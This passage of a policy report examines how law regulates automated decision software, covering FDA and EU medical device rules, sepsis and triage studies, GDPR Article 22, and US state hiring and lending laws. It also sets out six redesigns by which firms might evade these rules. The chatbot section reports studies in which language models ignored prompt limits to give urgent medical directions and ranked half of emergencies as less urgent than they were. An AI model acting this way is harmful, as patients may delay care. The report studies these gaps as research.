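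The FDA blocks this route when the decision is urgent. In one of its examples, a stroke algorithm uses the radiologist's written findings, rather than the scan itself, and other information from admission to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. The algorithm is still a device because it gives a specific, time-critical direction. The labelling condition blocks some other cases. If the FDA cleared the lung detector only for adults over 50, its result for a 30-year-old would not count as ordinary medical information. For non-urgent decisions within the label, the recommender seems to avoid regulation as a device if it meets the other criteria.

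### The statutory backstop

The U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services bring an exempt software function back under device law after finding that its use would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The Secretary must publish a proposed order with the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment before issuing a final order. This power covers decision support and software for records and test results, but not administrative or wellness software.

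The Secretary must consider four things:

- how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed
- how far the maker intends the software to support a professional's judgement
- whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis
- who will use it, and where

Severity therefore does matter, and an order could cover the chemotherapy list or the lung recommender. But the evidence is hard to get, because device makers' duty to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products doesn't apply to software outside the device definition. A patient whose follow-up came three months late may also never learn that software suggested the date. A separate clause preserves the FDA's power over software that meets the criteria for its highest risk class, which gives the agency another argument in the most dangerous cases.

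### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure in this area involved software that the FDA now treats as a device. Epic, which sells electronic health records, supplied a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals used without FDA review. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

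Michigan researchers measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher score to a hospital stay with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would get 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. The alerts were also often redundant because doctors had already started treatment. Only 183 of the stays with an alert, about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

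Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) investigated this redundancy in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using about 77,000 stays at the same hospital. The model scored 0.87 on predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 on only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 on only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so a validation that ignores the order of events would credit the software with the doctors' judgement.

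In 2022 the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In April 2024 the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis to go through its review. The agency had already listed sepsis alerts as devices in its 2022 guidance, and did so again this year.

Local training helps with differences between hospitals, but it also gives each hospital a different set of weights. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he wants these models regulated, but not as commercial devices. For a sepsis alarm, the framework would need at least a test on the hospital's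 own patients that counts only alerts raised before treatment.

### Europe regulates the doctor's software too

European law has no exemption for software whose advice a doctor can check. In Snitem (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses, even if a doctor decides what to prescribe. By contrast, the FDA lists drug interaction warnings for professionals among its examples of software that isn't a device.

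Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts software by the harm that a decision could cause.

| What the software informs or monitors | Class |
|---|---|
| Decisions about diagnosis or treatment that could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Decisions that could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery; vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | IIb |
| Other decisions about diagnosis or treatment; other physiological processes | IIa |
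| Other medical software | I |

Makers of class I software can usually certify it themselves. An outside body must assess software in class IIa or above, which also makes any AI in it high-risk under the AI Act. The software that produces the ranked list of chemotherapy drugs, exempt in the United States, would probably be in class IIb or III in Europe.

MDCG 2019-11, an EU guidance document revised in June 2025, explains how to apply the rule. Software that only stores, transmits or searches for data is not a device. A maker can divide a product into modules, and only those with a medical purpose have to meet the device rules. The maker must identify where each module begins and ends, and the combination must be safe and not impair the regulated modules.

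Splitting the pipeline into separate modules achieves much less under these rules. The lung recommender provides information for a decision about a patient's care, so it is itself a device, wherever its input comes from. A European maker has more reason to argue over the class, or to describe a module as administrative. For example, it could call the recommender a tool for scheduling follow-up appointments, but choosing the date from the size of a nodule would still be a medical purpose.

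In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax Rule 11, so that some software now in class IIa would fall into class I. There is a good case for this, because certifying every simple tool through an outside body is slow and costly. But it would make the boundary between the two classes more important, because makers of class I software could avoid both the outside assessment and the AI Act's high-risk duties. The proposal would also let makers agree planned changes with an assessment body in advance, much as American makers do.

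### Chatbots that give medical advice

A law based on intended use is hard to apply to a product that people use for almost everything. The FDA treats software that gives medical recommendations to patients as a device, since the exemption covers only advice to professionals. But when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Covington notes that the January guidance contains no policy on health chatbots.

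In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether such a disclaimer matches what chatbots do. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the FDA's criteria for exempt software and asked for help with preventive care and with emergencies. The models kept within the criteria on preventive care, but in emergencies they readily gave the specific, urgent directions that would make software a device. Prompt instructions were therefore not enough to keep a general model within the exemption.

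*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool's advice on 60 medical scenarios, each varied in 16 ways, for a total of 960 responses. ChatGPT Health rated 52 percent of the emergencies as less urgent than doctors did. It recognised textbook cases such as stroke, but in some scenarios it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. The scenarios were written for the test, so the results don't show how often real users come to harm.

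In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant had to work out what might be wrong in a medical scenario and where to seek care.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
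| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't follow a correct suggestion. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now well behind the best models, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the gap between the two rows comes from the conversation, which a test of the model alone doesn't include.

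The FDA began to address such products in August 2026 with a discussion paper on generative AI. By then it had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them not generative, according to MedTech Dive. In the paper, the agency considers rating each function by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency sees a continuum between informing users and directing them, and recognises that a chatbot may move along it during one conversation. A chatbot might begin by explaining what chest pain can mean and end by telling the user to stay at home.

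The FDA also recognises that such a device can change through its prompts, retrieval or guardrails, or because another company updates the underlying model. The responses it is considering range from keeping internal records to obtaining FDA authorisation before each change. Under one proposal, model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency for device manufacturers to rely on. Manufacturers would still have to evaluate the finished device (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026), and filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

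FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not even draft guidance. It takes no position on whether the agency would need new legal powers, and it leaves open which chatbots are devices. FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part rating but wants it to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. That would keep a general chatbot outside the framework as long as its maker could successfully disclaim a medical purpose.

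For chatbots that count as devices, the FDA is considering a test modelled on how hospitals assess doctors. It would combine benchmarks of medical knowledge and safe behaviour with confirmation in clinical use, which in some cases could mean only testing the chatbot on old patient records. The British experiment suggests that old records alone are a poor test for any tool patients use themselves, because the records already contain the symptoms that a worried person at home forgets to mention.

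## What happens when the law regulates only the final decision?

Medical device law applies to a product before any patient uses it, but laws on automated decisions mostly apply later, when a bank, employer or landlord decides something about a person. The woman whose loan application scored 0.08 needs a correct decision regardless of whether the model, the cutoff or the loan officer caused her refusal, and a law on refusals can protect her without establishing which one did.

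Such a law doesn't need a definition of AI either. A duty on refusals covers the 45 percent debt limit whether a committee chose it or a trained model found it. That difference matters under the EU AI Act. When California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, removed the term "AI" from its draft rules on automated decisions, a commenter feared that companies would call their algorithms AI and claim to be exempt. The CPPA replied that the rules apply to any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making.

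### Reasons for refusing a loan

American lending law is a clear example. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally tell an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving her completed application. It must also give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

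The official commentary on Regulation B deals with pipelines that mix scores, rules and judgement. The reasons must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. In the loan example, that would mean:

- If her score was above the refusal line, the bank must name factors that the model scored, such as her debts.
- If she had held her job for under six months, it must name that rule's factor, length of employment.
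- If the officer refused her, it must name what the officer considered in the file, even if the model had scored the same facts.

When the manager lowered the refusal threshold, the next applicant with a score of 0.08 became entitled to reasons based on the model instead of the officer's reading of the file, regardless of whether the new threshold counted as a change to the model.

These duties are still in force, and states are building on them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an automated-decision law signed in May, lets a lender use its federal notice as its state notice if it also contains what Colorado requires.

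The reasons can explain little, though. A lender may write "length of employment" without saying how it counted against the applicant. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so a bank whose model has 200 variables must choose a few, and two reasonable ways of ranking them can produce different lists. The woman can check that the bank recorded her four years correctly, but not whether the model gives those years too little weight.

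### Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further and restricts some automated decisions. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). The right doesn't apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person contest the decision and have a human review it.

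Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a word that has long worried lawyers, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. A bank could avoid the article by putting an employee at the end of the pipeline. If the bank bought its scores from another company, it might also be unclear whether anyone had made an automated decision.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a score bought from another company in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case*, a German bank refused a woman a loan because of a score that SCHUFA had supplied. She asked the agency to erase data about her and wanted to know how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weightings secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

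On that argument, Article 22 would have protected her from neither company. The bank made a decision, but perhaps not a solely automated one. SCHUFA's processing was automated, but it made no decision. The Court rejected the argument in four steps:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning, which can include calculating a probability that somebody will repay.
2. Producing the score is profiling, so it is automated processing.
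3. The score has a significant effect. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this was a finding of fact about how the bank behaved.
4. Any other reading would leave people unprotected. The agency would owe no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked.

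Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's warning that companies could circumvent Article 22 if it covered only the final decision, leaving "a lacuna in legal protection". The agency's score is therefore an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. According to Michalsons, the case then went back to the German court to decide whether national law permitted the scoring.

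The Court in effect moved the regulatory boundary from the final action back to the output, but only where the output nearly determines the action. This closed the gap for credit agencies but created some uncertainty, because an agency's legal position now depends on what its customers do. SCHUFA may be making a decision when it sends a low score to a bank that refuses 97 of every 100 people with that score, but only providing information when it sends the same score to a bank that refuses 60. The Court didn't specify what refusal rate makes a score a decision, and an agency may not know its customers' rates.

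The law is also less clear when a bank builds its own model and has a clerk confirm the results. The Court's broad reading of "decision" would seem to apply, but its argument about a gap in protection depended on two companies being involved.

### What the person is entitled to know

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to a CJEU press release, an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The remaining dispute was over how much the company had to tell her.

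The Court held that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can see which of her data it used and how. Giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It might help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a closed procedure.

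An applicant might learn that with €3,000 less debt, her estimated chance of default would have been 6 percent instead of 8. This is a better explanation than a list of four factors, but only the bank knows that it approves people below 7 percent. Telling her what would have got her the loan therefore requires both the agency's model and the bank's cutoff, and it is possible that neither company has both.

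In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, in a package separate from the AI Act amendments adopted this July. The new text would list when solely automated decisions are allowed and clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make automated lending easier to justify. The article would still apply only to "solely" automated decisions, so the incentive to add a human would remain.

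Britain has rewritten the version of Article 22 it kept after leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions, with safeguards, but treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. A clerk who confirms every refusal with a click would not count as meaningfully involved.

### How often do reviewers disagree with the software?

European data protection authorities took much the same view in 2018 guidance that calls for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. But a reviewer with both can still follow the software nearly every time.

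In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI favoured one racial group, they favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases, although they were free to disagree. The participants had no career at stake and knew little about the jobs, so professional recruiters might do better.

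Reviewers did better in a real child welfare office. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had information from the call and the family's records, which probably explains much of the difference from the hiring experiment.

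A low rate of disagreement between the reviewer and the software doesn't prove that the review is a formality, because the software may usually be right. If it makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 98 percent of the time. A reviewer who overturned 20 correct decisions at random and left all the mistakes in place would have the same rate of agreement. An inspector has to look at which decisions the reviewer changed.

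### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was meant to apply even when a person makes the final choice. It covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" discretion in hiring and promotion. Employers must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and tell candidates that they use the tool, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. Employers must publish this ratio, but the law doesn't require them to improve it.

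The city's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. If an employer gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight, and an interview and a work sample 30 percent each, the law applies. If it changes the weights to 32, 34 and 34 percent, the law no longer applies, although the score will still affect nearly as many outcomes.

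In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (4.6 percent of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3 percent). Some of the other employers may not have used such software, and others may have decided that a recruiter's involvement put them outside the law. Employers judge this for themselves and don't have to publish their reasoning, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. This might mean that the tools are fair or that employers with worse results didn't publish them.

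Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor and author of a book on hiring algorithms, told the human resources association SHRM that the law is "absolutely toothless" because of the discretion it gives employers.

A state audit later found that the city had the same trouble as the students. The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 possible violations. The agency struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

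Even an employer that complies may learn little from the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also let an employer leave out some historical data, as long as it discloses this.

### California and Colorado

Two states will apply new rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes their thresholds as "vastly different". The wording of each threshold determines how far a company can use a human reviewer to stay outside the rules.

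| Rule | The software's output must | What takes a decision outside |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Be the sole basis of the decision | Real human involvement, unless a third party's score nearly settles the matter |
| New York City | "Substantially assist or replace" discretion | Giving another criterion at least equal weight, without letting the output overrule other conclusions |
| California | "Replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making | A reviewer who meets a three-part test |
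| Colorado's 2024 law (repealed) | Be a "substantial factor" | Showing that the output didn't help to make the decision or couldn't alter it |
| Colorado's 2026 law | "Materially influence" the decision | Showing that the output was trivial or didn't affect the outcome; draft rules may widen this |

Under California's rules, human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision (Faegre Drinker, *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*). An employer can't pass this test with a clerk who clicks "reject" on everything, and would struggle to pass it with a trained recruiter who gets through 1,000 rejections in an eight-hour day, because she would have about 29 seconds for each.

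But the test depends only on the process. If the recruiter spends ten minutes on each file and still repeats every mistake the software makes, the employer's tool is outside the rules. The employer then doesn't have to give candidates notice, access to information about the tool, an opt-out or a human appeal. Even when a tool is covered, Zweifel-Keegan notes, the employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out or appeal if the tool solely assesses a candidate's ability to do the job, works, and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

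An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, according to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to be careful not to stifle the AI industry, and that the final rules reflect those concerns. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review now point out that a company can avoid the compliance work if it keeps enough human involvement.

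Colorado moved its regulation later in the pipeline. Its 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have required companies to assess high-risk AI systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Its replacement focuses on notices and rights for the people affected, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The replacement still covers more human-made decisions than California's rules do. It applies to technology whose output is more than a "de minimis" (trivial) factor in an important decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking someone. A recruiter's careful review doesn't by itself exempt the tool.

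In August the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two interpretations of "de minimis". Under the broader one, an output does not become trivial just because other factors mattered more. The narrower one brings back the repealed law's phrase and treats an output as trivial if it is not a "substantial factor". An output might not be a substantial factor if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

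The two interpretations could lead to very different results. Suppose a university has 1,000 applicants for 100 places and weights grades at 50 percent, an essay at 30 percent and a software score at 20 percent. It reruns the process without the software, and 12 of the 100 offers go to different people. Under the broader interpretation, every applicant the software helped to reject would have rights under the law. Under the narrower one, the university could argue that the score was trivial, even though 12 people missed out on a place because of it.

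According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the attorney general's office chose the narrower interpretation for its interim draft in October. The draft still presumes that an output about a person influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and reached a decision consistent with it. This presumption helps applicants because the company has to show otherwise.

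Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a good reviewer and a good tool will often agree. That is true, but the company holds nearly all the evidence about how it reached the decision, and a rejected applicant has none. The fairest way to rebut the presumption is for reviewers to record their own view before they see the software's. The broader August text listed this practice as relevant evidence. The narrower text listed the reviewer's authority, knowledge and analysis of other substantial information, and a result consistent with that information. A recruiter who read the software's "reject" first, then found something in the file to support it, could meet all these conditions.

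Crenshaw also wants Colorado to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as an if-then cutoff. The law's definition of automated technology seems to include these tools, because it covers any computation apart from listed exceptions such as calculators. An exemption would bring back disputes over whether a rule was learned or written by hand, which a law on decisions can otherwise avoid.

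Consumer groups have the opposite complaint. A lawyer for the privacy group EPIC testified in October that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for the harm they cause.

Enforcement may matter as much as the wording. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the duties, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before facing enforcement. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. A rule that depends on how thousands of recruiters read their files is expensive to check, so Colorado could easily repeat New York City's experience.

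### Harms that a rule on decisions misses

When a legal duty starts only after a refusal, the harm has already happened. In Colorado, a company has 30 days after an adverse decision to explain the software's role, and by then a rejected tenant may have lost the flat. Review on request also helps only the people who request it. Software might wrongly refuse 80 people a month. If ten of them ask for a review and reviewers correct all ten cases, 70 wrong refusals remain, and the software will make another 80 next month. A right of appeal is useless against harms such as a cyberattack or a pandemic.

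Some harms involve no decision that anyone could appeal. In Dwork and Ilvento's advertising example, new mothers never see a job advert, so they don't know that the job exists and no employer has rejected them. Colorado's law expressly excludes advertising, marketing and search. Higher prices can also fall outside the law. California's rules cover the "provision or denial" of housing and other services, so a tenant who gets the flat but pays $150 a month more because of a score may have no claim. Colorado's law covers worse terms only if they are reasonably likely to limit or effectively deny someone's access.

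Letters explaining individual decisions also reveal little about patterns. Each of 500 rejected applicants could receive a plausible and accurate reason even if the software rejects one ethnic group twice as often as another. Somebody has to compare the decisions to find the disparity. New York City's audits are meant to do this, but Colorado's new law no longer requires it.

The decision-maker often can't inspect the model. A landlord who buys a screening service may receive only the word "decline". Under Colorado's law, he must identify the software and the personal data it used, but only as far as the developer has given him that information. Developers must supply documentation if they marketed the product for such decisions. A human reviewer is supposed to understand the main factors behind an output, but the law doesn't require the developer to reveal the weights or source code. Applicants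 may correct wrong personal data but not a wrong score, so someone with an absurd score based on accurate data has to rely on the reviewer to notice it.

The SCHUFA problem could also arise in Colorado. The attorney general's notice acknowledges that the law doesn't explicitly cover a company that relies on software run by someone else. The notice gives the example of an employer that relies on results from a staffing agency's screening tool, and invites comments on which of them should owe the candidate an explanation.

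## Which redesigns get past each boundary, and what would stop them?

Companies can avoid a duty by passing it to another company, as the employer and the staffing agency might, or by changing the method, the label or the job title of the person who signs. A change that avoids one law may still fall under another.

### One pipeline and six redesigns

A pipeline might have four steps. A general-purpose language model reads a file and picks out the facts, a statistical model turns them into a score, written rules turn the score into an action, and an employee signs it. In a bank, the file holds a loan application and bank statements, the score is the chance of default, and the employee signs a refusal. In a hospital, the file holds a patient's notes, the score is her chance of deteriorating in the next 24 hours, and the employee signs a transfer to intensive care.

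Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 80 people a month and the hospital's software misses 100 of its 500 deteriorating patients. The bank, the hospital or a supplier then makes one of these changes:

1. It replaces the score model with written rules derived from it.
2. It splits the pipeline, so that the reader, the score and the rules come from three vendors.
3. It ships only the score and lets the customer set the threshold.
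4. It gives the employee who signs the title of reviewer and a button to overrule the software, but no time to use it.
5. It narrows the stated purpose, so that the instructions call the score an aid to planning.
6. It swaps the language model for a smaller one distilled from it, which gets more computation at run time.

Suppose also that none of these changes prevents any errors, so any change that escapes a rule is evasion. In the table, "caught" means somebody still has a duty under that regime to deal with the errors, and "missed" means nobody does. The bank guidance is SR 26-2, and the device law is American. The decision laws are the American duty to give reasons for refusing a loan, Article 22 of the GDPR and the new state laws.

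| Redesign | Frontier laws | EU AI Act | Bank guidance (bank) | Device law (hospital) | Decision laws (bank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Derived rules | Missed | Depends | Depends | Caught | Caught |
| 2. Several vendors | Missed | Caught | Caught | Depends | Depends |
| 3. Customer sets the threshold | Missed | Depends | Caught | Depends | Caught |
| 4. Nominal reviewer | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Depends |
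| 5. Narrower purpose | Missed | Caught | Caught | Depends | Caught |
| 6. Smaller distilled model | Missed | Caught | Depends | Caught | Caught |

Frontier laws miss all six redesigns because they address catastrophes rather than loan refusals. Only the last row should worry their drafters, since a distilled model can keep a dangerous ability while its training compute falls below the threshold. The bank guidance is weaker than the table suggests because supervisors can't enforce it directly.

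### The surprising results

The EU AI Act still covers a system when a firm adds a nominal human reviewer. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, suggest that a firm could avoid the Act by adding a "human veneer" to its software. They argue that if the software only gives advice that a person may ignore, it runs partly on people and has no real autonomy, so it arguably isn't an AI system. This argument seems weak because the Act's definition includes recommendations as well as decisions, and it requires only some degree of independence from human involvement, which a model that calculates a score by itself has. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement also doesn't affect how a listed use is classified.

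Yew and colleagues also cite an argument that medical software makers can avoid medical device law by having a professional review the output. That can work for a recommendation that a doctor has an afternoon to check, but not for a warning about the next 24 hours.

If the bank replaces the score with derived rules, those rules probably still count as AI under the EU Act, though the bank holds the records that would prove it. Even if the records are gone, a language model still reads every file, and the pipeline is high-risk if that model judges the applicant instead of just copying figures. Yew and colleagues call this sort of redesign "reverse AI-washing" and point out that the AI's errors carry over into the rules that follow it.

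When the customer sets the threshold, the result under the EU Act may depend on the vendor's instructions. Meyers and colleagues explain that a bank using a high-risk system has to monitor it in line with those instructions. A bank that chooses a threshold of 0.05 has departed from them if they say the vendor tested refusal thresholds between 0.08 and 0.12, but not if they say "choose a threshold that suits your business". The vendor has little reason to be precise, because a system with vague instructions is easier to sell and leaves the choice with the customer.

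In Europe, narrowing a product's stated purpose shifts the duty to a customer who uses it for something else. A bank that refuses people on the basis of a "planning" score has changed the product's purpose, and so becomes its provider. Yew and colleagues expect suppliers to respond by being "unimaginative" about what customers might do.

Splitting the pipeline works better in the hospital than in the bank. The FDA may consider how an exempt function affects a device function when one product contains both, but if the hospital buys the reader from one vendor and the score from another, it is unclear who has to test them together. Suppose the reader overlooks a recorded fever in 40 patients, and the score then rates 25 of them as safe. The score's maker can show that its model works on accurate notes, and the reader's maker can say that its product only summarises text, but neither has measured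 the 25 patients missed when the two are used together.

The Commission's draft guidelines would treat the bank's three vendors as supplying one system, but a company might still argue that the Act doesn't apply to it. In an example from Yew and colleagues, several AI models outside the EU label a video, an ordinary program merges the labels into one tag, and only the tag enters the EU. A lender's supplier could do the same by running the reader and computing the score abroad, then sending a German bank the single word "refuse". Recital 22 of the Act, which aims to prevent circumvention, covers output that a company abroad intends for use in the EU. It ought to cover "refuse", since the rule that produces the word only repackages the score. The company's argument is harder to reject if a person abroad reads the score and makes the decision.

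According to Sun and colleagues, Clearview AI also relied on a split, arguing that its facial recognition algorithm was neutral because it was separate from its database. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case doesn't show that splitting a product works in general.

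The bank's pipeline stays high-risk in Europe whichever model reads the files, but the duties on the distilled model itself depend on who made it. If the original provider distils it, the Commission treats it as part of the original model's life, so any systemic-risk duties follow it. Meyers and colleagues note that this principle doesn't apply if another company does the distilling, and the new model then has to reach the threshold on its own count. Two identical models could therefore carry different duties. Meyers and colleagues think the smaller model probably inherits the larger one's risks, and that would be equally true whoever distilled it.

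### How likely are these redesigns?

There is little evidence yet about which redesigns get past each boundary. Yew and colleagues study "avoision", meaning conduct that obeys the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and saves money. They found few documented cases under the AI Act, because companies were still working out how to respond to it, so the researchers rely mostly on precedents from other fields.

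The closest precedent for the derived rules comes from farming. EU law on genetically modified crops targets those altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned instead to radiation and chemicals that cause random mutations, and got crops with similar commercial traits. These crops may pose comparable or greater risks, according to Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Similarly, a bank that turns its model into rules would change its method but keep the same product.

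Compliance costs give firms a motive to evade the Act. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs. If an engineer can extract the rules in a month for €10,000, the bank might save most of the compliance cost. The estimates are older than the 2026 amendments, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls those changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. If Raposo is right, the amendments have delayed the incentive to evade without reducing it much.

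### Five remedies and what they cost

Assessing connected parts as one system is the most direct answer to splitting. Somebody would then have to count the hospital's 25 patients. But this approach can cover too much, as with the tool that only copies income from payslips. It also assumes that the set of parts is fixed. Meyers and colleagues describe supply chains that form only when a user makes a request, as software picks a model or service for that one task. A pipeline that can choose among five readers, four scores and three sets of rules has 60 possible combinations, and nobody will test them all thoroughly. An assessor could require the provider to limit the choice, but that would also prevent the provider from switching to a better component.

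Testing by function and effect still works when a redesign changes labels or methods, because the test depends on neither. An inspector would run the same files through both versions of the pipeline to see every decision that changed. If a bank's true rate of wrong refusals is 8 percent, a random sample of 1,000 refusals will usually give a figure between 6.3 and 9.7 percent, so two separate samples could easily hide a rise from 8 to 9 percent.

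Somebody still has to work out which decisions are wrong, and general-purpose models make that harder. Wang and colleagues explain that a model built for one task gives testers a clear target, a limited range of inputs, and results that others can reproduce. A general-purpose model on its own gives them none of these, which is a good reason to test the pipeline instead. When the language model has only one job in the pipeline, such as finding an applicant's income in her bank statements, testers can compare its output with the right answer.

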